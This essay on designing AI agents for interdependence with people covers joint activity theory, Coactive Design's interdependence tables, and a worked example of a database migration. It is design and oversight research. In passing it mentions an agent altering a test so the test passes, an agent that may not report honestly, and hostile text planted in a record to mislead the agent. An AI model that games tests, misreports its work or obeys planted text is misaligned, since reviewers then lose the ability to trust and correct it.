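# Interdependence instead of autonomy as the design target for AI agents

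## Two aims for the design of AI agents: autonomy and interdependence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. For example, a system that collects a person's receipts, fills in the tax return and files it is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains a tax rule is not. Most developers of agents aim for autonomy, meaning how much the agent can do and decide without a person. A research tradition from robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) starts instead from interdependence, meaning the ways people and machines rely on each other when they share a piece of work. In this approach, a designer works out who will need what from whom before deciding what the machine should be able to do.

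### What agents do at the end of 2026

Researchers and companies disagree about what makes a system an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes two company definitions: OpenAI's "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and Anthropic's, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both make independence part of what an agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and operates and takes actions in an environment, and treats its degree of independence as the developer's choice. Users in a study by Shome and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent cite, were also not quite sure what an agent could do or what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to type a request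 because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

Frontier agents, those built on the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person days. Their ability is usually measured by the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR expects an agent to succeed at a given rate, such as half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 50% horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*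 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), followed in November. By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Developers also run agents in teams, sometimes large ones, where one agent assigns work to others. Feng and colleagues therefore define a "user" as any person or AI that issues the original request.

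### Two senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" has two meanings, which Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues call self-sufficiency and self-directedness in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in "autonomous region". Someone can easily have one without the other. A bookkeeper who could close the company's accounts unaided, but who needs a manager's signature on every entry, is self-sufficient without being self-directed. An eighteen-year-old in a first flat is often self-directed before being self-sufficient, free to make every household decision but not yet able to cook a meal.

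Machines show the same split. The early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Because failure would have cost so much, the agency had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite mistake over-trust, which means leaving a machine free to act in a situation beyond its abilities. Designers therefore try to raise ability and permission together, but when they succeed, the people around the machine often cannot tell what it is doing or what it will do next. David Woods, one of the paper's four authors, calls such machines "strong silent automation".

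Feng and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, make nearly the same distinction. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, which is close to self-directedness. By this definition, a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it is left to run in the background all day. Both sides therefore agree that an agent's ability does not by itself determine how much it should decide.

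An agent's ability also varies from task to task. Bradshaw and colleagues insist that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation. A home thermostat does its limited task well, but it wasn't designed to work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Frontier agents can do far more, but their results are still uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office, and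 none met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Naam (2026) tried to quantify the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing what OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives those internal figures as about 16 minutes (after an adjustment) and nine minutes. Because the horizons are extrapolated rather than measured, and everyday research work differs from a benchmark in more than difficulty, the ratios are probably best read as a sign that a gap exists. Still, an agent that can finish some tasks that would take a person a week may need help with much shorter tasks of another kind.

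### From function allocation to levels

Long before AI agents existed, engineers used function allocation to decide what to automate. They listed the functions a system needed and assigned each one to a person or a machine. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that contained eleven statements about what people or machines did better. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment, among other things. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, routine work, computation and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator.

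Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build, and they were right. In *Automation as alien*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan calls their list "well out of date", because sensors and computers now exceed people in many of the abilities that Fitts credited to humans. De Winter and Dodou's *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011) defends the list as a simple theory of automation, whatever its faults as a design guide. On this view, engineers automate tasks that machines do better than people, and automating other tasks makes little sense.

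A deeper difficulty is that the division is fixed. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, illustrates this with the two navigation functions of an airliner, lateral (the course over the ground) and vertical (climb and descent). Pilots usually handle both during takeoff. They may automate the vertical function in the climb, often automate both in cruise, and may take one back during descent. A fixed division would require designers to automate neither function, only the lateral one, only the vertical one, or both for the whole flight, and none of these options is practical. The same objection applies to the other traditional strategies Inagaki describes, which are to automate everything that technology allows and leave people the rest, or to assign each function to a person or a machine, whichever costs less.

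Many arrangements also fall between "the person does it" and "the machine does it". When an aircraft's collision-avoidance system predicts a mid-air collision, it calls out an instruction such as "climb, climb, climb". The pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they may disregard the call if they are sure it is wrong. Researchers developed autonomy levels to describe this middle ground, using an ordered scale from full human control to full machine control. The best-known version, which Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, intended as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. In their model, a designer picks a level separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

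Levels made function allocation much more flexible, but they still treated a job as a set of functions over which people and machines divide control. Other researchers rejected this view. As de Winter and Dodou recount, Sidney Dekker and David Woods urged developers to stop asking "who does what" and ask how automated systems could become good team players. They objected that handing a task to a machine changes the rest of the work. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a household robot that does many things "on its own". Its owner now has to set goals, monitor progress and step in when the robot goes wrong. How well the owner can do this depends on what the robot lets the owner know and do.

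### One bug fix, two questions

Suppose a coding agent has found out why an online shop empties customers' baskets when they log in, and has written a fix. Its level of autonomy determines whether it may merge the fix itself, adding it to the project's shared code. Feng and colleagues define five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. If the user is an approver, the agent could wait for approval before merging, while an observer would watch it merge the fix.

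A designer who starts from interdependence asks what the reviewer must be able to see, predict and change. The literature calls these requirements observability, predictability and directability. The reviewer may want to know which explanations of the fault the agent ruled out, and whether it altered a test to make the test pass. She may want to rely on it to leave the payment code alone. If she suspects the fault lies elsewhere, she needs a way to redirect the agent before it finishes the wrong repair. The agent also needs things from her, such as being told that the company allows no changes after noon.

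Two tools at the same level of autonomy could both wait for approval, while one shows the user a 900-line change with a button under it and the other shows the suspected cause, the evidence for it and the lines most likely to be wrong. A team could also let its agent merge fixes without asking and still keep all of that visible. The two approaches overlap. Feng and colleagues discuss at every level how the user keeps control, and for several levels they ask how user and agent should communicate. Designers who aim for interdependence still have to decide whether the agent may merge. The disagreement is over which decision should come first and shape the others.

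### Who holds each view

The levels view comes from the human-factors work of Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. Feng, McDonald and Zhang at the University of Washington have restated it for AI agents. They want developers to choose a level deliberately, not necessarily the highest, and they think the lowest suits high-stakes work that calls for expertise. They attribute the industry's focus on automating tasks partly to benchmarks, which mostly measure how accurately an agent completes a task alone.

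The interdependence view comes largely from Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and from colleagues such as Woods, Robert Hoffman and Alonso Vera. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) compare playing a sheet of music as a solo with playing it as a duet. The notes are the same, but the duet players must also coordinate with each other, which takes skills a soloist doesn't need. Johnson and Vera argue that a more capable machine needs more of these skills. They point out that more advanced airliners typically require longer pilot training than their predecessors, and that the US Department of Defense found that its investments in autonomy raised operating costs.

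Advocates of interdependence acknowledge that autonomy is appealing because people are expensive, make mistakes, and have limited abilities that restrict what some systems can do. Sometimes a person cannot take part. Bradshaw and colleagues mention NASA's Remote Agent, software for distant spacecraft, where signals to and from Earth take too long for controllers to deal with an urgent problem. But they treat such cases as exceptions, and in 2013 they expected machines to remain limited in generality "for the foreseeable future". Johnson and Vera also expected people to remain vital to all but the simplest systems. Agents that can finish tasks that would take a person a week cast doubt on those expectations, and it is unclear how much of the argument for interdependence depends on them.

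Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. In laboratory experiments, researchers vary how much a machine partner does alone and measure how the pair performs. Simulator studies examine how operators cope as automation takes over more of their task, including when it fails. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, differently designed robots attempted the same tasks. More recent trials compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone, and tests of language models examine whether a partner can follow, anticipate and redirect what an agent does. Case reports and usage records cover agents already at work. The older experiments allow close comparisons, but the machines they tested could do far fewer things than a frontier agent. In usage records, the people who chose how much to let an agent do usually also chose its task, so the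 effect of the design is hard to isolate.

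## The theory of joint activity and its three requirements

The theory behind the interdependence view began as an account of conversation. In *Using language*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) argued that talking is a joint action, which people carry out by coordinating with each other. Johnson and Vera later applied the book's comparison between a solo and a duet to machines. Duet partners have to decide jointly when to begin, how fast to go and where to slow down. If Clark played his half of a Mozart duet once alone and once with a friend, someone who heard only his part might notice no difference, but he would be doing two different things. Clark calls playing alone an autonomous action and playing half of a duet a participatory action, which a person performs only as part of a joint one. If he is right, an agent's score on tasks it completes alone is weak evidence of how well it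 would coordinate with anyone.

To coordinate, people need common ground, meaning knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and know they share. The words "and know they share" are surprisingly hard to make precise. In the book's chapter on common ground, Clark imagines standing on a beach with his son, looking at a conch shell. He knows the shell is there, his son knows that he knows, he knows that his son knows that he knows, and so on without end. The third step of this chain already contains eight statements for two people and 27 for three, so nobody can be keeping track of it. Clark's solution is a shared basis. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is some basis *b* such that:

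- every member has the information that *b* holds;
- *b* indicates to every member that every member has that information;
- *b* indicates to every member that *p*.

In the beach example, *b* is the scene in front of Clark and his son, and *p* is that a shell lies between them. Each still has only his own belief about what is common ground, and that belief can be wrong. Clark might think they had both taken the shell for a snail's, and learn otherwise only when his son asks, "What snail shell?"

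### The basic compact

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended Clark's account to relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high-school football. It defines work as joint activity if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half a paper and paste the halves together are working in parallel rather than jointly. Because these conditions are a definition, no experiment could refute them, but they could turn out not to be very useful.

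People who intend to work together enter into a basic compact, a usually unspoken agreement to take part and to coordinate. They accept that they may have to set aside some of their own short-term goals. They also agree to repair common ground when it fails, and to tell the others before dropping out. Klein and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers leaving a party. Bob doesn't know the way home, but Alice does, so he follows her car. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would alone and avoid a shorter but more complicated route. If a third person arranged the convoy and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed to it, he may see her turn down side streets, decide that she is lost, and drive off. Alice may then circle back to look for him.

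Common ground can also fail without anyone noticing. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker asked an associate to send a colleague the "presentation" from an earlier talk, so that the colleague could give the same talk in Vienna. The associate sent the slides but not the handouts for an exercise. The colleague didn't know the handouts existed, so he didn't ask for them, and the speaker took his silence to mean he had everything. They found the mistake the day before the flight. Klein and colleagues call this pattern the fundamental common ground breakdown and report finding it repeatedly in the incidents they studied. Their evidence is a collection of cases, so it doesn't show how often such breakdowns occur. They also claim that some loss of common ground is inevitable, which is plausible but untested.

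*Reconsidering Common Ground* (Koschmann and LeBaron, 2003) examined Clark's theory in an operating room and suggested describing joint activity without the "troublesome notions of grounding and common ground". Grounding is the process by which people try to establish that a listener has understood what they said (Clark and Brennan, 1991, *Grounding in communication*). One difficulty is that an observer can only infer shared belief from what people do. Much of the practical advice would still hold without the concept of common ground. Without a theory of mutual belief, a designer can still find out whether a display lets one person see that another has noticed an alert.

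### What interdependence means

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) define interdependence in steps, starting with a single party and its task. They found the usual definition, mutual dependence, too simple.

The theory begins with capacity, which is everything a party needs to perform an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. A robot that fetches sodas must be able to plan a path, open the refrigerator and recognise the right can. It also needs enough battery for the trip and, if its owner wants the drink within 30 seconds, enough speed. A party is dependent when it lacks a required capacity in a given context, and independent when it lacks none. This definition doesn't involve any other party, so a robot with a flat battery in an empty building is dependent even though no one is there to help it.

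Other parties become involved when someone sets up a relationship. The reason for the relationship may be a missing capacity or a rule about who is allowed to do what. For example, a coding agent that is able to merge its own fix still needs a reviewer if it isn't allowed to merge it. The remedy is whatever mechanism the designer provides to meet that need.

Making up for a missing capacity can create new dependencies. A guide dog can help a blind person avoid obstacles, but the dog then needs to know where the person wants to go. It has this need only because the person relies on it as a guide. The designer of such a partnership therefore has to provide for both needs, and providing for the second may create a third.

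Johnson and colleagues also require the relationship to be complementary. A cargo car can't move without an engine, but the engine has no room for cargo, and the coupling between them has to fit both and bear the load. The two are interdependent only because of the joint activity. If nobody wanted the cargo moved, the engine could leave without the car.

Finally, a dependency can be hard or soft. If it is hard, the joint activity can't go ahead unless someone meets it. Meeting a soft dependency only makes the work faster, better or more robust. "I'm running late" and "It has started to rain" are examples of soft support. Interdependence, then, consists of the complementary relationships through which parties in joint activity meet each other's hard and soft dependencies.

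The distinction between hard and soft interdependence matters more as machines improve. As an agent becomes more capable, it loses the hard dependencies that came from inability, but soft ones can remain. It may be able to repair the online shop without help and still do better if someone mentions that customers began complaining on Tuesday. How much such support helps is an empirical question. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) wrote that soft interdependence can distinguish great teams from good ones, and the 2014 paper repeats the point. In both papers, this is the researchers' own observation, without measurements.

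### The substitution myth

The guide dog helps explain what human-factors researchers call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Dekker and Woods objected to this belief when they criticised function allocation.

Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study of airline pilots by Nadine Sarter and David Woods. A pilot had programmed an approach to one runway, including limits on the aircraft's altitude at various points. When air traffic control switched the flight to a parallel runway, the pilot entered the change, and the software deleted the altitude limits even though they still applied. The only sign of the deletion was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Of the 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and another 12 noticed too late to keep within the limits,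 leaving two who recovered in time. Because the software had taken over following the limits, the pilots had the new task of checking whether it had deleted any that still applied.

Johnson and colleagues cautiously write that giving automation a larger or smaller role *may* change the other activities in complex ways. A few good examples are enough to establish that, but not how large the change usually is or that it is usually for the worse. A dishwasher also changes the work, since someone has to load it, but few households would go back to washing by hand. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, make a much stronger claim, that many combinations of people and machines perform adequately only because the people adapt to uncooperative machines. Testing that would require comparing such machines with more cooperative ones on the same task.

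### From ten challenges to three requirements

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, turned the theory into a list of things that machine partners would have to do. A decade later, Johnson and colleagues matched eight of the ten to three requirements:

| Requirement | Challenge | What the machine partner has to do |
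|---|---|---|
| Observability | 5. Revealing status and intentions | Make its state, aims and next actions obvious |
| | 6. Interpreting signals | Read the signals that others give about theirs |
| | 9. Managing attention | Help others notice what matters without flooding them |
| Predictability | 1. Basic compact | Accept the joint goals and its role, and signal if it can't or won't continue |
| | 2. Adequate models | Keep track of what others intend and whether they are in trouble |
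| | 3. Mutual predictability | Act predictably and anticipate what others will do |
| Directability | 4. Directability | Let people adjust its behaviour as conditions change |
| | 7. Goal negotiation | Convey its goals and revise them with the others |
| None in particular | 8. Collaboration | Treat every plan as tentative and open to negotiation |
| | 10. Cost control | Help keep the effort of coordinating down |

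Johnson and colleagues saw collaboration as present throughout their approach and did not address cost control directly. Their grouping also shifted the theory's emphasis. Klein and colleagues treat the basic compact as the foundation of joint activity and common ground as a separate requirement, alongside predictability and directability. In the later version, the compact is one of several ways to make behaviour predictable, and observability replaces common ground. The relationships between the parties then determine what their common ground has to include.

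The three requirements are themselves a matter of definition. Whether a machine that meets them makes a better partner is an empirical question.

### Each requirement in both directions

**Observability** requires a machine to show the relevant parts of its own status, and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings, in a form the person can understand. The machine must also be able to observe and interpret the person's state and intentions. An autopilot does not meet this requirement if it compensates for ice building up on a wing without showing the pilot that it is working harder than usual.

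A machine that reports everything doesn't satisfy the definition, which covers only what is relevant and requires that the other party be able to interpret it. A complete log of an autopilot's corrections would include the ones that reveal the ice, but the crew might never find them. Designers have tried adding a sound that plays whenever the automation is active, but according to Klein and colleagues, the people who had to listen to it usually removed it. Alarms that sound at a fixed threshold don't solve the problem either, because they tend to go off too early or too late. Sarter and her colleagues had more success with tactile signals, which let pilots keep track of the automation without interrupting their other work.

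The person's side can fail as well. During an army exercise, a brigade commander saw an important event appear on a display the whole staff shared. The technology gave him no way to tell whether one officer had noticed it, so he radioed the officer to point it out.

**Predictability** requires a machine to act regularly enough that people can rely on its behaviour when they plan their own actions. People must be predictable to the machine too, and each must take the other's likely actions into account. Johnson and colleagues use the term for both acting as a partner expects and acting in a way that lets a partner work out the goal, although other robotics researchers treat the two separately.

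By the definition, a machine that makes the same mistake every time can be predictable to someone who knows about the mistake. If the flight software always deletes altitude limits when the runway changes, a pilot who knows this can enter them again. The deletion surprised the pilots in the simulator because a human crew member would have kept the limits. Predictability concerns whether others can plan around the machine's behaviour. How good that behaviour is depends on the machine's capacity. A machine could therefore meet all three requirements and still do poor work. Even so, it might be a better partner than one that errs less often but at random, as long as someone knows where it goes wrong and can correct it.

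Klein and colleagues argue that making machines more adaptable also makes them less predictable. They add that the more a system adjusts to its operator's way of working, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust to the system, because its changes could be confusing. This may not hold for every kind of adaptation, since an agent that learns to report in its user's preferred format probably becomes easier to work with.

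**Directability** requires that people can change what the machine does, through commands, suggestions or new information, and that the machine can influence people, for example by warning them or asking for help. The fourth of the ten challenges covered only people's influence on the machine, and Johnson and colleagues added the reverse.

A person can direct a machine only if its state is observable early enough, and its next actions predictable enough, for a command to make a difference. In the case of the icing wing, a crew that learns of the problem only when the autopilot is close to its limit takes over an aircraft that is already hard to handle. Even if the autopilot hands over control as soon as the crew asks, the crew has lost most of its chance to influence what happens. Likewise, an agent that stops when told to is directable only in a very limited sense if it has already emailed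 every customer.

### How much is enough

Johnson and colleagues tell designers to aim for enough of each requirement to support the relationships they have chosen, and warn against maximising any of them. Klein and colleagues list the burdens of coordination: the time people spend waiting for each other, the effort of handing over work, the work done in the wrong direction before everyone hears of a change, and the difficulty of tracing a fault when many parties are involved. A relay team could run 400 metres with 24 runners instead of four. Each runner would be fresher, but the team would lose more time in the extra handovers than it gained.

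The requirements can also conflict. A machine that acts on every hint from its operator is easy to direct but may be hard to predict. One that explains every step is observable, but the operator may miss the chance to intervene while reading the explanations.

The meaning of "sufficient" is clear only once the designer has decided which relationships to support. Johnson and colleagues use an interdependence analysis table to make that decision. Relying on the designer's decision is a weakness as well as a strength. If the designers of the flight software never considered that pilots would rely on it to remember altitude limits, they could have met every requirement on their list and still produced the failure in the simulator.

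### The assumption of a willing partner

The basic compact assumes parties willing to cooperate. In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought no machine "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the kind of compact people make. They expected future agents to take part, at best, as a young child might, interpreting language literally and missing nuance. They mention William Clancey's view that true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets a party have projects of its own. Clancey preferred to call machines assistants. Klein and colleagues had some sympathy with his view, but kept the language of teamwork because it might help developers avoid unpleasant surprises.

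Part of their pessimism is out of date. One of their examples was a navigation service that could offer the shortest route but not the least confusing one, because it couldn't tell which roads and landmarks the traveller already knew. A language model can ask the traveller. But a machine that understands what a commitment involves may still not keep it, and the theory still assumes willingness. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) says that joint activity requires all parties to be willing to contribute. It turns eight characteristics of a good partner, such as being observable and knowing one's own limits, into a questionnaire. In three studies, 409 participants played a card game, checked facts with a chatbot or used a route planner for electric cars, and their answers distinguished better partners from worse ones. But the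 questionnaire measures only how cooperative a partner seems. The paper applies it even to the route planner, which it regards as having little or no agency.

Several ways of achieving observability, predictability and directability depend on the agent's willingness, although the definitions don't mention it. For example, the agent may have to report honestly what it intends, that it is in trouble or that it is giving up. Other methods depend less on willingness, such as watching what the agent does in a shared workspace or setting limits on its behaviour that a separate system enforces. Klein and colleagues recommended such limits partly because a malicious or faulty agent could not exempt itself from them.

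## How the Coactive Design method works, step by step

Johnson and colleagues divide the Coactive Design method into three processes. In identification, the designer works out who could do each part of a job and who could help. In selection and implementation, the designer chooses which of these relationships to support and builds features to do so. In evaluation of change, the designer checks how each new feature has affected the other relationships. If the result is bad, the designer returns to an earlier process, so a team may go through the processes several times.

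### Filling in the table

In the identification step, the designer fills in an interdependence analysis table. Before starting, the designer needs to know who is on the team, what each member can do and what conditions they will work in. The leftmost columns break the job into tasks and subtasks, as in ordinary task analysis. The next column lists the capacities each subtask requires, such as sensing an object, recognising it or deciding what to do with it.

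The remaining columns come in sets, and each set describes one way of sharing the work. The first column of a set is for the performer, who has the main responsibility for the subtask, and the others are for parties that might support the performer. For one person and one robot there are two sets. The robot performs and the person supports in one, and they swap roles in the other. The designer then colours each cell, using colours that mean different things for performers and supporters:

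| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it without help | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Help could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Help is necessary |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

For example, a robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is a yellow performer, and a person who could point out the mug is a yellow supporter. A robot that can lift at most 50 pounds is an orange performer for anything heavier, and whoever lifts the other end is an orange supporter.

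The performer's colour shows whether there is a weakness, and the supporter's colour shows what kind of relationship is possible. For the supporter, orange means hard interdependence, yellow and green mean soft interdependence, and red means that the performer has to work alone. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to look for missing capacities that someone else can supply, unreliable performers whom someone else can back up, and overlapping abilities, where help is optional. A green performer with a green supporter is easy to overlook because the job would get done anyway, so a designer who was only allocating functions would have no reason to look at that pair again.

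### A robot that can't tell whether it can get through

Johnson and colleagues demonstrate the table on a system from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis on collaborative control, an approach in which a robot can ask a person for help with seeing and deciding. While driving, Fong's robot could ask "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, it decided for itself.

The robot could avoid obstacles, but it wasn't fully reliable at judging whether an obstacle was passable. That makes it a yellow performer, and the person, who could often judge better, a yellow supporter. If the designer chooses to support this relationship, three requirements follow:

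- The person must be able to see the obstacle, because nobody can judge an obstacle without sensing it (observability).
- The person's judgement must have some way of changing what the robot does (directability).
- The robot must reliably notify the person that it needs help before it goes on (predictability).

Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer. Whenever the robot was uncertain, the screen showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question, and the answer determined what the robot did next.

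Johnson and colleagues call this solution sufficient, but it only works when the robot detects that it is uncertain about an obstacle. If the robot confidently mistakes a rock for tall grass, it won't ask for help, and the person will never see the picture. The value of the person's help therefore also depends on the robot's ability to recognise its own uncertainty, which a designer could easily leave out of the table.

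### Choosing features and checking their effects

Designers can usually meet a requirement in more than one way, and Johnson and colleagues expect the choice to remain "more of an art than a science". Their main criterion is whether a feature is sufficient. They also favour features that serve several relationships. For instance, periodic progress updates let a partner know how far the work has got and when it is finished.

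Sometimes the table shows only one workable option. Johnson's team used the method in a virtual round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, in which an operator controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The delay meant the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team worked hard to make its walking reliable. The operator could easily recognise a hose, so the team didn't write software for that. The operator and the robot could each position the robot's hand, though neither did it perfectly, and the team supported both options.

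The same project shows why a designer has to evaluate changes. To automate picking up the hose, the team recorded a successful attempt as a script and replayed it. They could have predicted a problem from the table, which rated the robot as unable to verify its own grasp. Replaying the script without a pause meant the operator couldn't verify it either. After many failures, the team let the operator go through the script one step at a time, with a preview of the next action. This wasn't enough, because any failure still meant abandoning the script and making a new one. The team was satisfied only once the operator could also change, repeat or skip an action.

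### An illustration: moving a customer database

As an invented illustration, suppose a company wants to move 400,000 customer records to a new system. It gives the job to a language-model agent and one engineer, who has looked after the old system for years but has never learned the new one's import language. A designer might rate them as follows:

| Subtask | Required capacity | Agent performs | Engineer supports | Engineer performs | Agent supports |
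|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match old fields to new ones | Know how staff really use each field | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Write and run the import program | Know the new import language | Green | Red | Red | – |
| Merge duplicate customers | Judge whether two records describe one person | Yellow | Yellow | Orange | Orange |
| Choose when to switch | Know how long the switch takes and when the company can spare the database | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
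| Switch over and watch for faults | Notice faults early enough to go back | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

The agent can work out what most fields mean from their contents, but it doesn't know that the sales team uses the "fax" field to mark customers who have asked not to be phoned. The engineer remembers that, but has forgotten other oddities that the agent could find by looking for values that don't fit. The engineer is good at judging whether two records are duplicates, but can't search 400,000 records for them, so the engineer has a hard dependency on the agent. The agent knows that the switch will take six hours, but not that the company's biggest sale starts on Friday. During the switch, the agent can watch the error logs while the engineer hears from colleagues who answer the phones.

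Each subtask has at most four paths, since either party could perform it, with or without help. Matching fields and watching for faults allow all four. Only the agent can do the import, and only alone. The engineer can't merge duplicates alone and the agent can't choose the time alone, so each of those subtasks has three paths. Multiplying these gives 4 × 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144 ways to share the job.

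The designer doesn't need to support all of them. Suppose the engineer chooses the time with the agent's help, while the agent does everything else, with the engineer's help wherever that is possible. The designer can then derive these requirements:

- For matching fields, the engineer needs to see each proposed match with some sample values, and to know which matches the agent doubts. The agent must not import anything until the engineer has checked the list. When the engineer corrects a match, the correction has to reach every record.
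- For merging duplicates, the engineer can't read every merge, so the agent has to pick out the doubtful pairs. It also has to follow a known rule about which pairs it merges without asking, and the engineer must be able to separate two customers again.
- For choosing the time, the agent has to give the engineer an estimate of how long the switch will take, and a warning if the estimate changes. The engineer has to tell the agent the chosen time and be able to postpone it.
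- For the switch itself, each needs to know what faults the other has noticed. They should agree beforehand on what would make them go back to the old database, and either should be able to start the return.

The import yields no requirements of this kind, because the engineer can't help with it. It depends entirely on the agent, much as everything in the virtual competition depended on the robot's balance, so the designer should test it extra thoroughly, perhaps with a trial run on a copy of the data.

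Suppose a new model merges duplicates so reliably that the designer changes the agent's rating from yellow to green. The engineer's help can no longer add reliability, so the designer removes the list of doubtful pairs, which saves the engineer several days. But while reading those pairs, the engineer had also been noticing fields that the agent had matched wrongly. Removing the list therefore makes the engineer's help with the first subtask less effective, which nobody intended. After evaluating the change, the designer might show the engineer a small random sample of finished records instead.

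The better model doesn't help the agent choose the time, because the agent lacks information rather than skill. Access to the company calendar would help more.

Calvert's (2026) dissertation on robots that walk and handle objects, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, applies similar reasoning to an operator's screen. If people have good reason to trust a robot's balance, the screen may not need to show it. If object detection often fails, the operator probably needs to see it in detail all the time.

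### The same job with an autonomy level

The designer might make the engineer an approver on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, which means the agent needs the engineer's permission before important steps. This settles who is allowed to do what, which the colours don't specify. A level is also quick to choose and gives the agent a rule for steps that nobody thought to put in the table.

However, the designer wouldn't know from the level alone that the engineer can't read the import program, which would make approving it close to a formality. The designer also wouldn't know that the agent has to supply an estimate before the engineer can choose a time, or that the engineer should see sample values from each field. Choosing a separate level for each subtask would bring the two approaches closer together but, as with the online shop's bug fix, wouldn't determine what the approver sees. A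 designer could use the table to work out what the two parties need from each other, and a level to set the agent's permissions.

### How much the ratings depend on judgement

Every colour in the database table is an estimate, and another designer might reasonably have chosen differently. Yellow is especially broad because it covers any performer that is less than fully reliable. An agent that wrongly merges one pair in three gets the same colour as one that wrongly merges one in 100,000. The engineer should check the first agent's work closely, but checking the second's as closely may waste time.

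Later users of the method have added numbers to the analysis. *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (Calvert, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) analyses a robot that plans its steps as it walks over rough ground. The paper's table has columns for reliability and time, with entries such as 0.11 seconds to plan the next three footsteps and two seconds to take one. The robot can do everything itself except choose the destination, but the operator can review a plan, adjust its settings or reject it. Review is on by default, and the operator can switch it off to let the robot walk without stopping. The team first used these reviews to catch failures during development, and kept them as an option once the robot could walk continuously.

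Numbers can also give a false impression of precision. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) converted the colours into scores, from three for green to zero for red, and added them up for four simulated agents in a maze. As performers, the "collector" and the "neutral" agent both scored nine. But the neutral agent couldn't collect tokens at all, and the collector was poor at helping teammates, so the equal totals hid the differences that mattered most for sharing the work. They also note that the method resembles a Fitts list in that the designer still breaks the work into functions and rates who can perform each one. They think it improves on a Fitts list by also covering who needs help and who can give it.

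*A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), a survey, also criticises the approach for not considering robustness and security. In the database example, a customer's record might contain text that someone wrote to mislead the agent. The designer could add "recognise hostile text" as a required capacity, but nothing in the method would prompt them to.

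### Large teams and open-ended work

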